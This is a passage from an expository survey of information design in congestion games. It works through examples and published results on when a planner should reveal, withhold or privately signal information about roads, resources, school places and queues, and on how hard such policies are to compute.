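The planner can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition. For example, the planner could issue a warning on half of the bad days and say "no warning" on all other days. A warning then raises the probability of a bad day to 1, and "no warning" lowers it to 1/3. Drivers hear a warning on a quarter of days, so the average probability is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

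On the graph, each message is a point on the cost curve. The average cost of a policy with two messages is the height, at the original belief, of the straight line between its two points. The lowest average cost the planner can reach is the height at that belief of the lower convex envelope, the highest convex curve that never rises above the graph. If the cost curve is convex, every such line lies on or above it, so silence is best. If the curve is concave, the line between its two ends is the lowest, so full disclosure is best. Griesbach and colleagues use this method to study unknown demand, and note that the best public policy never needs more messages than there are states.

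In the quadratic example, A takes 1 + t + x² hours and B takes 1 + y². Drivers need to know only m, the average of t given the message. The roads take equally long when a share (1 − m)/2 of drivers takes A, and every trip then lasts 1 + (1 + m)²/4 hours on average. This time is convex in m, so saying nothing is the best public policy. Since m averages zero over all messages, the average trip under any policy lasts 1.25 hours plus a quarter of the average of m². Any policy that changes what drivers expect therefore lengthens the average trip, and full disclosure lengthens it most.

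With linear travel times, the same calculation gives 1.5 + m/2 hours. This is a straight line in m, so every public policy gives the same average travel time of 1.5 hours, as long as both roads stay in use.

The method also explains why, in the example where t was −2 or +2, a poor forecast did harm while a perfect one helped. The cost curve in that example is above the straight line joining its ends at every point between them, by 1/4 of an hour at m = 0 and by 1/2 an hour at m = ±1. A forecast that is right three times in four moves drivers' expectation of t to −1 or +1, where the gap is largest. When shocks of −T and +T are equally likely, either silence or full disclosure is best, whatever the size of T.

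### When a vague message is best

On other pairs of roads, something in between is best. In an example from the 2022 paper by Griesbach and colleagues, the two states are equally likely, and a different road is the variable one in each state.

| | Hours on road 1 with share x | Hours on road 2 with share x |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | x |
| State 2 | x | 2 |

If the state is fully disclosed, all drivers take the variable road in both states and the trip takes an hour. If nothing is announced, they all take road 1, which also takes an hour in both states. If drivers put a probability q of at most 1/2 on state 2, a share 2q takes road 1 and the average trip takes 1 − q + 2q² hours. This is less than an hour for any q strictly between 0 and 1/2.

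The planner can use this by sending a vague message throughout state 1 and 41% of the time in state 2, and announcing state 2 otherwise. After the vague message, q is about 0.29, drivers use both roads, and the average trip takes 0.879 hours. Over all messages the average is 0.914 hours, about five minutes less than under either silence or full disclosure. (The paper gives 25% as the optimal figure instead of 41%, but that yields 0.925 hours.)

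### Linear costs on networks

The 2022 paper's guarantee that full disclosure is best on series-parallel networks does not cover this example, because it requires that only the fixed part of each road's travel time be uncertain.

For parallel roads, the proof of the guarantee is short. Let road j take b_j + a_j·x_j hours with traffic x_j, where b_j is its expected fixed delay, and let total traffic be 1. If a given set of roads all take equally long, their common time is

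(1 + Σ b_j/a_j) / Σ (1/a_j),

with both sums taken over that set. This is a straight line when plotted against belief, because each b_j is an average over the states.

The equilibrium time c is the lowest of these lines. At time c, each road in use carries (c − b_j)/a_j, and these amounts sum to 1. Any other set of roads leaves out some of these roads or includes roads for which the formula gives zero or less. Its total at time c is therefore at most 1, so its common time cannot be below c. The lowest of several straight lines forms a concave curve, so full disclosure is best. Griesbach and colleagues extend the argument to all series-parallel networks by building them up from smaller ones.

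The argument fails on Braess' network, where opening another route can make everyone slower. Suppose the link between the two routes takes either no time or an hour, with equal probability. If drivers expect it to take μ hours, the average trip takes 2 − μ hours when μ is below 1/2 and 1.5 hours when it is higher, which is a convex function of μ. Under silence, μ is 1/2, nobody uses the link, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. Under full disclosure, everyone uses the link when it takes no time, and every trip then takes 2 hours. Trips still take 1.5 hours when the link takes an hour, so the average rises to 1.75 hours.

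The later paper, where the number of drivers is unknown, gives an example on Braess' network in which the best policy reveals only part of the information. The travel time on a narrow road, in hours, now equals the traffic on it. A wide road takes half an hour, and the link takes three minutes. Total traffic is 1 on busy days and 2/5 on quiet days, and busy and quiet days are equally likely.

| Public policy | Expected total hours of all drivers |
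|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.670 |
| Silence | 0.665 |
| Announce half of the quiet days | 0.655 |

When drivers know that a day is quiet, they all take the link and need 51 minutes, whereas they would need only 42 if they all avoided it. The best policy therefore announces only half of the quiet days. When drivers hear no announcement, they put a probability of 5/6 on the day being busy, which is just high enough to keep everyone off the link. If the planner left more of the quiet days unannounced, this probability would fall and some drivers would start using the link.

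To see how often this matters, Griesbach and colleagues computed the best public policies on models of six real road networks: Sioux Falls, Eastern Massachusetts and four areas of Berlin. For each network, they drew 40 pairs of origins and destinations and let demand be either high or a fifth as high, with equal probability. None of the networks is series-parallel, yet full disclosure was optimal in every case on five of them and in 98% of cases on the sixth. But drivers' costs were only 0.4% to 0.6% higher with no disclosure than under the best policy, and the best policy's costs were still about 1% higher than if a planner had assigned drivers to routes.

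These figures are weak evidence about convex travel times. In the original data set, delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, but the study replaced this with a linear function. That removes the curvature that makes announcing the traffic level harmful on two roads of different lengths. The study also models all of a city's traffic as travelling between a single origin and destination.

### Moving to an uncertain resource

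*Information Design in Spatial Resource Competition* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2019) studies people who must decide whether to travel to a resource that may not be there, such as ride-hailing drivers considering a trip to a stadium. If the resource is there, each of k movers gets F(k), which falls as k rises. The total, k·F(k), rises with k, but by less with each extra mover. Moving has a cost, which may differ between people, and staying is worth zero.

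Several equilibria can exist for the same belief. In some, several people randomise, and those among them with higher moving costs must move at least as often as those with lower ones. But Yang and colleagues prove that the equilibrium with the highest welfare always has a threshold, where the people with the lowest moving costs go, the rest stay, and nobody randomises. If people believe that the resource is there with probability q, and are ranked from lowest to highest moving cost, the last to go is the highest-ranked person i for whom q·F(i) exceeds their moving cost. The best public policy therefore amounts to announcing how many people should go, and it needs at most two different numbers.

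The paper plots the gains for 20 people under various assumptions. In one setting, F(k) is 1/k^0.9, each move costs 0.25, and the resource is there with probability 0.8.

| Policy | Number who move | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 4 if the resource is there, otherwise 0 | 0.119 |
| Silence | 3 | 0.143 |
| Best public policy | 2 or 3 | 0.221 |
| Planner assigns people | 1 if the resource is there, otherwise 0 | 0.600 |

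Full disclosure prevents wasted trips but attracts a fourth person, who adds only 0.03 to the total take and spends 0.25 getting there. The best public policy announces "two" 30% of the time when the resource is there and 58% of the time when it is not, and otherwise announces "three". After "two", the probability that the resource is there is 0.67, just too low to attract a third person. After "three", it is 0.87, just too low to attract a fourth.

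Yang and colleagues report that the best public policy beats both silence and full disclosure in most of their settings. These gains depend on people knowing who should move. If the 20 people here had no way to agree on that, they would all move with the same probability, and moving would be worth as much as staying. Expected welfare would then be zero under every public policy.

Data from the world's largest fishery, a real competition of this kind, also suggest that public announcements have limited effects. *The value of information in a congested fishery* (Englander, Karp and Simon, 2025) estimates a model in which fishing firms receive public and private signals about where the fish are densest. Its point estimates imply that more precise public information would barely change welfare, while more precise private information would raise it.

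### How many school places are there?

Many cities assign school places centrally. Families rank the schools they know, and an algorithm called deferred acceptance matches students to places. Escobar and Montes (2025), in *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets*, ask whether the authority should reveal how many places there are. In their model, students choose how many schools to investigate, at a cost for each, and apply to every school they investigate. Every school has at least as many applicants as places and ranks its applicants by its own lottery.

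Searching more helps a student but lowers other students' chances of getting in. Suppose there are places for 15/16 of all students. If each student applies to one school, the chance of getting in is 15/16. If each applies to two, the chance at any one school falls to 3/4, and the chance of getting into at least one is still 15/16. The extra search lets students find schools they like better, but they search more than is good for them as a group because each ignores the effect on everyone else's chances.

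Escobar and Montes prove that full transparency about the number of places is never the best public policy, provided that students would search less if they knew places were plentiful. If students already search that little without an announcement, silence is best. Otherwise, the authority can improve on full transparency by sometimes sending the same message when places are scarce as when they are plentiful.

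In one example that fits the paper's model, a school's value to a student is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each investigation lowers the student's payoff by 0.17, and students can investigate at most two schools. In half of all years there is a place for every student, and in the other half there are places for only 15/16 of them.

| Public policy | Schools investigated | Average payoff |
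|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2 | 0.275 |
| Full disclosure | 1 if plentiful, 2 if scarce | 0.276 |
| Announce scarcity in 42% of scarce years | 2 after an announcement, otherwise 1 | 0.298 |

When students know that places are scarce, they all investigate a second school, and their average payoff is 0.223. It would be 0.299 if they all stopped at one. Under the third policy, they all stop at one in 58% of scarce years, because students who hear no announcement consider scarcity too unlikely to investigate a second school.

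The theorem assumes what Escobar and Montes call "non-negligible capacity", which ensures that students search more when others do. This assumption is stronger than its name suggests. With uniformly distributed values, their formula requires places for at least 15/16 of students if nobody can investigate more than two schools, and for about 99% if the limit is three. The result is therefore proved only for mild shortages, although these conditions may not be necessary.

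In this model, if all schools share a single lottery, one student's search no longer affects another's chances, and full transparency is best. Warning students about poor odds can also help if it leads them to schools with empty places. Chile and New Haven have run programmes that tell families their chances and encourage them to add schools to their applications.

Information about the schools themselves can help or harm students. Telling each student which school they would like best reduces search and makes everyone better off. But telling them which they would like least can do harm when searching takes little effort, because they then add that school to their list and take places from students who value it more.

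### Agents who should spread out

In the road and school examples, harm arises because people ignore how their choices affect others. *The Cost of Informing Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Maximum Coverage Problems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and Marden, 2023) shows that disclosure can do harm even when each agent's payoff is exactly what that agent adds to the total. The agents, such as surveillance drones, choose which resources to cover. Each resource counts only once, so an agent gets nothing for covering one that another agent already covers.

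In one example, agent 1 can cover resource A or B, and agent 2 can cover B or C. A is worth 1, and C is worth nothing. B is worth 1.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.90 otherwise, for an average of 0.999. If the agents are uninformed, the only equilibrium is for agent 1 to cover A, which is worth slightly more than B on average, and agent 2 to cover B, for an expected total of 1.999.

If both agents learn that B is worth 1.01, a second equilibrium appears. Agent 1 may cover B, which leaves agent 2 nothing to gain from either option. Agent 2 may then cover the worthless C, and agent 1 has no reason to return to A, so the total is only 1.01. Including the cases where B is worth 0.90, the expected total in the worst equilibrium falls from 1.999 to 1.099. As both possible values of B get closer to 1 and the larger one becomes more likely, the loss approaches half the original total.

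Ferguson and colleagues prove that it never exceeds half. The next table gives their bounds on the ratio of total value with disclosure to total value without it, for a policy with s different messages.

| Equilibria compared | Lowest possible ratio | Upper bound on ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | s |
| Worst | 1/2 | 2s |

Disclosure cannot harm the best equilibrium because these agents are in effect a team. A designer may therefore need to withhold information only if they cannot steer the agents to that equilibrium.

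The designer could instead change the payoffs. One rule also pays agents something for covering a resource that others cover. When there is no uncertainty, this rule gives the best possible guarantee for the worst equilibrium. Under it, disclosure can reduce the value of the worst equilibrium by at most about 37%, instead of 50%, but can now also reduce the value of the best equilibrium by about 37%.

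In the example that approaches this limit as the number of agents grows, one agent covers a group of shared resources, exactly one of which is valuable, and every other agent has a small private resource to cover. If the others don't know which shared resource is valuable, they cover their private ones. If they find out, they all go to the valuable one, which the first agent already covers, and the value of every private resource is lost.

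## Is it better to inform only some players, or to tell them different things?

A planner who can message drivers individually can tell them different things. On the two quadratic roads, where the best public policy is to reveal nothing, private messages can reduce the average trip to the planner's optimum of 1.2292 hours. Telling a sixth of the drivers the truth and the rest nothing has the same effect on traffic.

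### Advice that every driver does best to follow

Road A again takes 1 + t + x² hours and road B takes 1 + y², where t is −1/2 on good days and +1/2 on bad days. The planner wants 7/12 of the drivers on the better road. Suppose an app draws a separate message for each driver, naming the better road with probability 7/12 and the worse road otherwise. All drivers know this rule. If they all take the road named in their message, the trips take the following times.

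| | Hours on road A | Hours on road B |
|---|---|---|
| Good day | 0.840 | 1.174 |
| Bad day | 1.674 | 1.340 |

A driver told "A" assigns probability 7/12 to a good day and expects 1.1875 hours on A and 1.2431 on B, so takes A. A driver told "B" assigns probability 7/12 to a bad day and expects 1.2708 hours on B and 1.3264 on A, so takes B. Following the message saves either driver 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average. The two messages are equally common, so the average trip takes 1.2292 hours.

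This check is the obedience condition. Let P(s) be the probability of state s, r_i(s) the share of drivers whom the planner sends to road i in that state, and c_i(s) the travel time on road i when everyone obeys. For every recommended road i and every alternative j, the condition requires

Σ P(s) · r_i(s) · (c_i(s) − c_j(s)) ≤ 0,

with the sum taken over the states. The weights r_i(s) appear because a driver who hears "take road i" has reason to believe in the states where the planner sends that message often.

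On 5 days in 12, the app sends a driver to a road that is 20 minutes slower than the other one. Drivers still follow its advice because they can't tell from the message which days those are. If the app recommends the better road to a share 1/2 + d of all drivers, obeying saves d − 4d² hours on average, so drivers obey for any d up to 1/4. At d = 1/4, traffic is the same as when a bulletin announces t to everyone. By varying d, the planner can therefore produce any outcome between those of silence and the bulletin, and the best choice is d = 1/12.

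Critics could object that identical drivers get unequal advice. Ambrogio and colleagues reply that the policy is fair in expectation, because every driver on the same journey has the same chance of each message. This argument works if the app randomly assigns messages again every day. Each driver then saves an average of 75 seconds per trip compared with getting no messages. The argument is less persuasive for a single day, because a driver who gets the message "B" expects a trip longer than the 1.25 hours everyone would need without the app.

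Private advice also works only when players are uncertain about something. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) show that if players know all the costs and the game has a convex potential, private messages can produce only random mixtures of Wardrop equilibria. In Pigou's example, if an app told half the drivers to take the road that always takes an hour, they would know that the other road now took 30 minutes, and they would switch.

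### When drivers compare messages

Each message is weak evidence about the day, so drivers who pool several messages learn more than the planner intended. When 7/12 of the drivers are on the better road, A is 20 minutes faster on good days and 20 minutes slower on bad days, so a driver should take whichever road is more likely to be better. A driver who is told "B" but hears that two friends were told "A" should join them on A.

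Suppose all drivers form groups, compare messages and follow the majority.

| Group size | Share on the better road | Average trip in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 1.229 |
| 3 | 62.4% | 1.234 |
| 5 | 65.3% | 1.244 |
| 7 | 67.7% | 1.256 |

Groups of up to five drivers who share their messages still do better than drivers who hear nothing, but groups of seven do worse. Drivers in very large groups can work out which road is better that day, and the average travel time rises to 1.3125 hours, the same as with the bulletin. A planner who knew that drivers shared messages in groups of three could put 7/12 of them on the better road again by naming it to 55.6% of drivers instead of 58.3%. But the planner would have to know the group size, and no such adjustment would work if drivers shared their messages in a public chat room.

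A rival app that sold drivers accurate information about which road is better would find customers and cause similar trouble. When everyone else follows the planner's advice, a driver who always knows the better road needs 1.09 hours on average, over eight minutes less than a driver who follows the advice.

Drivers may also learn about road conditions by driving. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, simulate a planner who advises the same drivers twice about a safe road and a risky one. If the drivers learn only from the advice, the planner does as well as in a single round. The planner does worse if drivers who take the risky road discover its condition, or if drivers can count the cars around them. In some of these cases the best policy is to reveal the risky road's condition in the second round, so that nobody tries it in the first round just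 to learn about it.

### How much private messages can gain

*Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025; first appeared in 2017) is an early demonstration that a planner can reduce congestion in this way. It applies the theory of persuasion to traffic networks with uncertain road conditions.

*The Power of Signaling* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020) studies how much signaling can lower congestion. One of its examples has three roads and two equally likely states. In the linear version, the travel times in hours are as follows, where x is the share of drivers on the road.

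| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | x | 1 |
| State 2 | x | 2 | 1 |

No public message helps here. If a message makes state 1 at least as likely as state 2, road 1 would take more than an hour on average if anyone used it, so nobody does. Drivers use road 2 until it takes an hour on average, and the rest take road 3, which always takes an hour. If state 2 is more likely, the same holds with roads 1 and 2 swapped. Every trip therefore takes an hour on average under every public policy, including silence and full disclosure.

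If the planner reveals the state to a random half of the drivers and tells the others nothing, the informed half take the variable road and need 30 minutes. The uninformed drivers take road 3, because guessing between roads 1 and 2 would take 2 hours half the time and 30 minutes otherwise, or 1.25 hours on average. The average trip falls to 3/4 of an hour, which is the planner's optimum. Nobody's trip is longer than under a public policy, so the complaint about unequal treatment is weaker here than on the quadratic roads.

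Nachbar and Xu prove that the gain can never exceed the price of anarchy. If full disclosure costs at most r times the planner's optimum in every state, no public or private policy can reduce that cost by more than a factor of r. This is because no policy can cost less than the planner's optimum, which also limited the harm from full disclosure on linear roads.

With very many small drivers and travel times that are linear in traffic, private messages can therefore save at most a quarter of the travel time under full disclosure. The three-road example reaches this limit. The bound also applies to the gain from private messages over the best public message, and for any r some example reaches it. The gain over silence has no such bound, as in the example of the two neighbours who shared a lane.

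Nachbar and Xu also consider players who must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. This requirement is weaker than obedience because the advice only has to be good on average over all the messages. In another of their linear examples, any driver sent to one of the slower roads would do better on a different road, so the best private advice is full disclosure and the trip takes an hour. If drivers must sign up beforehand, the planner can reduce the trip to 3/4 of an hour, while a driver who stayed out would need at least 1.25 hours. Self-driving cars that go wherever the service sends them might fit this case, but human drivers can still ignore the advice after hearing it.

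Keeping one player ignorant can also remove a bad equilibrium. In a game that Nachbar and Xu describe as a bank robbery, two robbers each choose between a pile of cash and two safes, one of them empty. If both choose the same safe, both leave with nothing. The cash is worth 0.5 and the gold in the full safe 0.6. The full safe also holds a crystal, which the first robber can avoid damaging when he opens the safe. If the second robber has gone for the cash, he can then take the crystal too and leave with 1 instead of 0.5. If both know which safe is full, they may both go for it, and the worst equilibrium has an expected total of about 1.05. No public message guarantees more. If only the first robber knows, he always opens the full safe, the second always takes the cash, and the total is 1.6.

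### When private advice can reach the optimum

The quadratic roads are a favourable case because they are equally good on average. If one road is usually better, the planner may be unable to persuade as many drivers as it wants to take the other one.

Tavafoghi and Teneketzis analyze this for two roads with linear congestion. Fully informed drivers shift twice as far as they should in response to a difference between the roads. Private advice can fully correct this if the uncertainty about the risky road is large relative to the average difference between the roads.

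Ambrogio and colleagues give a condition for private advice to reach the planner's optimum. Suppose each road's travel time is a fixed delay plus its share of the traffic, and the optimum uses both roads in every state. Let Δ be the average difference between the two fixed delays and σ² the variance of that difference. Private advice reaches the optimum exactly when σ² is at least |Δ|(2 − |Δ|).

In the paper's example, road 1 has a fixed delay of 2 hours, and road 2 has a fixed delay of either 1.8 + v or 1.8 − v hours, with equal probability. Δ is 0.2, so the condition holds when v is at least 0.6.

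| v | Silence or full disclosure | Best private advice | Planner assigns drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 2.395 |
| 0.3 | 2.400 | 2.386 | 2.384 |
| 0.6 | 2.400 | 2.350 | 2.350 |
| 0.8 | 2.400 | 2.315 | 2.315 |

Uninformed drivers put 40% of the traffic on road 1, but the planner wants an average of 45% there. The extra drivers will take road 1 only if they believe road 2 may be bad enough today, and they can't believe that if road 2's delay hardly varies. Making road 2 less predictable therefore shortens the average trip, provided that someone who knows its condition advises drivers privately. With linear costs, public announcements don't shorten the average trip, which stays at 2.4 hours.

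With three or more parallel roads, advice reaches the optimum if the empty roads all take equally long on average and their delays vary independently, again assuming the optimum uses every road. Correlated delays can prevent this. Suppose three roads take 1 + h, 1 + 1.5h and 1 hour when empty, plus their shares of the traffic, where h is +0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. The planner sends more drivers to the first road when h is negative, so a driver sent there infers that h is probably negative. But a negative h shortens the trip on the second road even more. The driver expects 1.297 hours on the first road and 1.287 on the second, and so takes the second. Ambrogio and colleagues show that drivers disobey in this way whenever the second road's delay varies between one and two times as much as the first's.

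### Telling the truth to only some drivers

A planner may prefer to give honest reports to only some people. Suppose a share s of the drivers on the quadratic roads know t. The others expect the two roads to be equally good on average, so they split evenly between them. If s is at most 1/2, all informed drivers take the better road and need 1 + s/2 + s²/4 hours on average, while the uninformed need 1.25 + s²/4.

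| Share informed | Hours for the informed | Hours for the uninformed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 1/6 | 1.090 | 1.257 | 1.229 |
| 1/3 | 1.194 | 1.278 | 1.250 |
| 1/2 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |

Informing a sixth of the drivers puts 7/12 of the traffic on the better road, just as the random advice did, but it changes who benefits. If the same people are informed every day, they keep a ten-minute advantage, while everyone else's trip is 25 seconds longer than if no one were informed.

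The arrangement is also unstable. When between 1/6 and 1/2 of drivers are informed, any uninformed driver would gain by becoming informed, but doing so lengthens the average trip. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016) finds the same kind of range in a model with better- and worse-informed drivers. If the information is free and available to everyone, drivers sign up until at least half have it, and the average trip is then as long as if the information had been broadcast to everyone.

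Wu and colleagues prove that the advantage of one traffic service over another never grows as drivers switch from the second to the first, and disappears once the first is large enough. This holds on any network, however accurate the services are. Subscribers to any service do at least as well as people with no information. In their two-road example, an accident on one road triples the delay that each car adds there, and drivers who know about the accident lose their advantage once they make up 4/15 of all drivers.

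Informing only some drivers doesn't always harm the rest, as it does on the quadratic roads. When an accident reduces a road's capacity, informed drivers who avoid that road leave more room for uninformed drivers. Wu and Amin (2019), in *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State*, give an example where everyone gains. They mainly study a city that wants to keep traffic off a residential street when its messages reach only some drivers.

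A thousand drivers choose between a main road and a side street. The main road takes 15 minutes, plus 1 minute for every hundred cars on it, or 3 minutes for every hundred if there has been an accident. Accidents happen on 30% of days. The side street takes 20 minutes, plus 2 minutes for every hundred cars. The city wants at most 250 cars on the side street.

| Who hears what | Average number of cars above the limit | Average trip in minutes |
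|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears anything | 56 | 26.1 |
| Everyone hears the truth | 75 | 25.3 |
| 13.3% hear the truth | 40 | 25.6 |
| Everyone hears the best signal for the city | 40 | 25.8 |

The city can achieve the minimum of 40 once 13.3% of drivers get its signal. If more drivers get it, the city must report "no accident" on some days when there is one to stay at the minimum. Once 25% of drivers get the signal, the best policy is to report 53% of accidents, and sending it to more drivers changes nothing. If the city could choose who gets the signal, it would tell 13.3% of drivers the truth. Those drivers would average about 24 minutes and the others 25.8. If anyone could subscribe, the share would rise to at least 25% and everyone would average 25.8 minutes.

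The table also shows that keeping the side street quiet and keeping trips short are different goals. Telling everyone the truth gives the shortest average trip of the four options, but puts the most cars above the limit.

### Queues that only some customers can see

A queue raises the same question, since a person who joins makes later arrivals wait longer. Suppose one server takes a minute per customer on average, and being served is worth 2.2 minutes of a customer's time. Five potential customers arrive per minute on average. Arrivals are Poisson and service times are exponential, as is standard. A customer who joins gains 1.2 minutes if the server is free and 0.2 if one person is there, but loses 0.8 if two are. Customers who can see the queue therefore join if it holds fewer than two people, including the one being served.

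| Share who can see the queue | Share of time with two people there | Total gain per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| 28% | 45% | 0.475 |
| All | 81% | 0.355 |

If nobody can see the queue, people join until the average gain from joining is zero, so the total gain is also zero. If everyone can see it, they fill every gap immediately. Most who join then gain only 0.2 minutes and delay the next person by much more. If 28% can see it, the others stay away because they would spend an average of 2.22 minutes on a service worth 2.2. The total gain is a third higher than if everyone could see the queue, but those who can't see it gain nothing.

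### When players' information becomes more alike

Private messages work by giving drivers different information. Navigation apps that draw on the same data make drivers' information more alike, even if no driver learns more about the roads. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) studies this change separately from any change in accuracy. Under its definition, information becomes more similar if two conditions hold. Each message must stay as common as before. A player who receives a message must also think it more likely than before that any given other player received the same message, and no more likely that the other player received any particular different message.

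They prove that in congestion games with two actions and linear effects of crowding, making players' information more similar can remove symmetric pure equilibria but never add any. In a symmetric pure equilibrium, all players follow the same rule for turning messages into actions, without randomising. Suppose the rule is to go only after receiving certain messages. When information becomes more similar, players who receive one of those messages expect more company and have less reason to go, while players who receive any other message expect fewer others to go and have less reason to stay away. Either group may then want to break the rule. The result is reversed in games where players want to do the same as others, such as a run on a bank.

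For example, suppose two drivers each hear "clear" about a shortcut on half of all days. A driver who hears it gains 10 minutes by taking the shortcut alone, but loses 5 if both take it. A driver who doesn't hear it stays on the main road. If the messages are independent, a driver who hears "clear" knows there is a 50% chance that the other heard it too. Taking the shortcut then gains 2.5 minutes on average, so it is an equilibrium for both drivers to take it whenever they hear "clear". If that chance rises above 2/3, taking the shortcut loses time on average, and this is no longer an equilibrium. Always staying on the main road isn't an equilibrium either, because a driver who took the shortcut alone would gain 10 minutes. With identical messages, there is therefore no symmetric pure equilibrium.

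Basak and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish whether costs then rise or fall, and in this example either can happen. With independent messages, the two drivers together gain an average of 2.5 minutes a day. With identical messages and no way to coordinate, each takes the shortcut with probability 2/3 after hearing "clear", and together they gain nothing. But if they have agreed that only one of them ever uses the shortcut, they gain 5 minutes a day with identical messages. That agreement would fail with independent messages, because the other driver would gain by using the shortcut too.

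## Can the best disclosure policy be computed, and do tolls remove the need to withhold?

On the two quadratic roads, a planner who gives private advice needs only one number, the share of drivers to send to the better road. The task grows quickly when a finite number of drivers, who may have different options, choose between several roads. Twenty drivers can be assigned to three roads in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways. A private policy sets a probability for each assignment in each state, so with two states the planner has to choose about 7 billion probabilities.

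The expected total cost and the obedience conditions are both linear in these probabilities, so the best policy is the solution to a linear program. Computers solve linear programs quickly relative to their size, but the size of this one triples with each additional driver.

### Counting drivers instead of naming them

Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, make the problem smaller by using the fact that a driver's travel time depends on how many others take the same road, not on who they are. Counting only the number of drivers on each road, twenty drivers can split across three roads in just 231 ways. For each state, split, driver and road, the algorithm tracks the probability that the split occurs and the driver is sent to that road. With two states, this gives 2 × 231 × 20 × 3 = 27,720 probabilities, which are enough to check every obedience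 condition, even if some drivers can't use some of the roads.

The planner still has to turn these probabilities into advice for each driver. The algorithm first draws a division, the number of drivers on each road, which gives each driver a known chance of each road. It then draws an assignment that matches both the division and those chances. For example, if two of three drivers should take road A and each has a 2/3 chance of it, the algorithm picks at random the one who stays off. Zhou and colleagues show how to do this quickly even when the drivers' chances differ.

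With public messages, the planner chooses which beliefs to create. For a fixed assignment of drivers to roads, the beliefs that make it an equilibrium satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and the best of them is easy to find. Checking every assignment would again take 3.5 billion steps. Zhou and colleagues instead sort beliefs by the number of drivers on each road and by which switches between roads would benefit a driver. With three roads there are six possible switches, so there are at most 231 × 2⁶ = 14,784 cases.

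Both methods are fast only when there are few resources. With ten roads, 20 drivers can already divide in about 10 million ways.

### What makes the problem hard

Zhou and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal public policy is NP-hard when there are many resources, even if all players have the same options. In their construction, each state makes one resource good, some others bad and the rest ordinary. A useful message has to group states so that no resource is good in one and bad in another. Finding such groups amounts to colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, a well-known hard problem.

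Finding a nearly optimal policy is hard whichever equilibrium the players reach, even if the computed policy is judged by its best equilibrium and the optimal policy by its worst. But "nearly optimal" means within a factor of 1 + 1/(5N) for N players, or 0.2% with 100 players. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out fast methods that come within 1% of the optimum in large games.

Zhou and colleagues leave the question open for private messages and many resources. They conjecture that the problem is NP-hard even when players know all the costs, and they prove that a key step of the standard solution method is NP-hard.

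Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games*, find a different dividing line between easy and hard cases. Players may use several roads in a row and, like some of Nachbar and Xu's, decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. If all players share an origin and a destination and costs are linear, a fast algorithm finds the best policy for any number of roads. The planner again needs only the number of drivers on each road, and finding the policy reduces to a standard problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest cost.

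If players have different options, the problem becomes NP-hard, even when each player uses a single resource, costs are linear and nothing is uncertain. Finding the lowest-cost assignment is still easy, but finding a lottery over assignments that every player would agree to follow is hard. This doesn't contradict the first algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, which allows for different options, because the hard cases require the number of resources to grow.

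### Allowing a good outcome and ensuring it

Both algorithms from Zhou and colleagues assume that players settle on the equilibrium the planner prefers. Much depends on this assumption in one of their examples, which has two drivers and two equally likely states.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 for one driver, 1 each for two | 2 | 1.2 |
| State 2 | 2 | 0 for one driver, 1 each for two | 1.2 |

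The total cost is 2 under both silence and full disclosure. The best public policy uses two messages, each of which raises the probability of one state to 0.8. After the message that favours state 1, one driver takes road 1 at an expected cost of 0.4 and the other takes road 3, for a total of 1.6. But joining the first driver on road 1 would also cost 1.2, so it is an equilibrium for both to take road 1, at a total of 2.4. (The paper avoids the tie by making road 3 slightly cheaper.)

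A cautious planner could send slightly weaker messages. If the messages raise the probability to only 0.79, sharing road 1 is no longer an equilibrium, and the total is 1.62. Privately telling only one driver the state lowers the total further, to 1.2. That driver takes the good road whatever the other does, and the other takes road 3 because guessing between roads 1 and 2 would cost 1.5 on average. No other equilibrium exists.

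With very many small players, a planner in a resource-selection game doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium the players will reach. In *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025) prove that if every resource's cost strictly increases with use, then any way of informing the players leads to exactly one equilibrium outcome. Equilibria minimise the expected potential, which is strictly convex in the use of each resource. Suppose two equilibria produced different use after some combination of messages. If half the players in each group followed the first equilibrium and half the second, the expected potential would be lower than in either, which is impossible because both minimise it.

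On the quadratic roads, the planner can divide drivers into 12 equal groups each day and recommend the better road to seven of them. Every equilibrium then puts 7/12 of the traffic on that road. Achieving an outcome exactly requires a finite number of possible traffic patterns and shares that are ratios of whole numbers, so that equal groups can produce them. The planner can come as close as desired to any other outcome that satisfies the obedience condition.

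The result holds even if some players are indifferent about obeying. In an example by Koessler and colleagues, firms decide whether to enter a market where the price is 1 minus the share of firms that enter. Production costs 1 with probability 1/4 and is otherwise free. Under any public policy, firms enter until the expected profit is zero. A planner can instead split the firms into four equal groups and tell three of them to enter when production is free and one when it is costly. The total expected profit is then 0.125. A firm told to stay out would expect to earn zero by entering, but if a noticeable share of these firms entered, the price would fall and they would lose money.

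If costs can stay flat as use rises, or if players use several resources at once, equilibria may differ in traffic, but they all have the same expected total cost. The guarantee fails when players benefit from others choosing the same resource. For example, if a platform is worth joining only when enough others join, there is still an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the advice and stays away.

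*Information Design in Large Anonymous Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021) shows that as the number of players grows, outcomes approach those of the model with very many small players. The guarantee should therefore be a fair guide to a city's traffic, though not to a game between two drivers.

### Drivers who accept a slightly slower road

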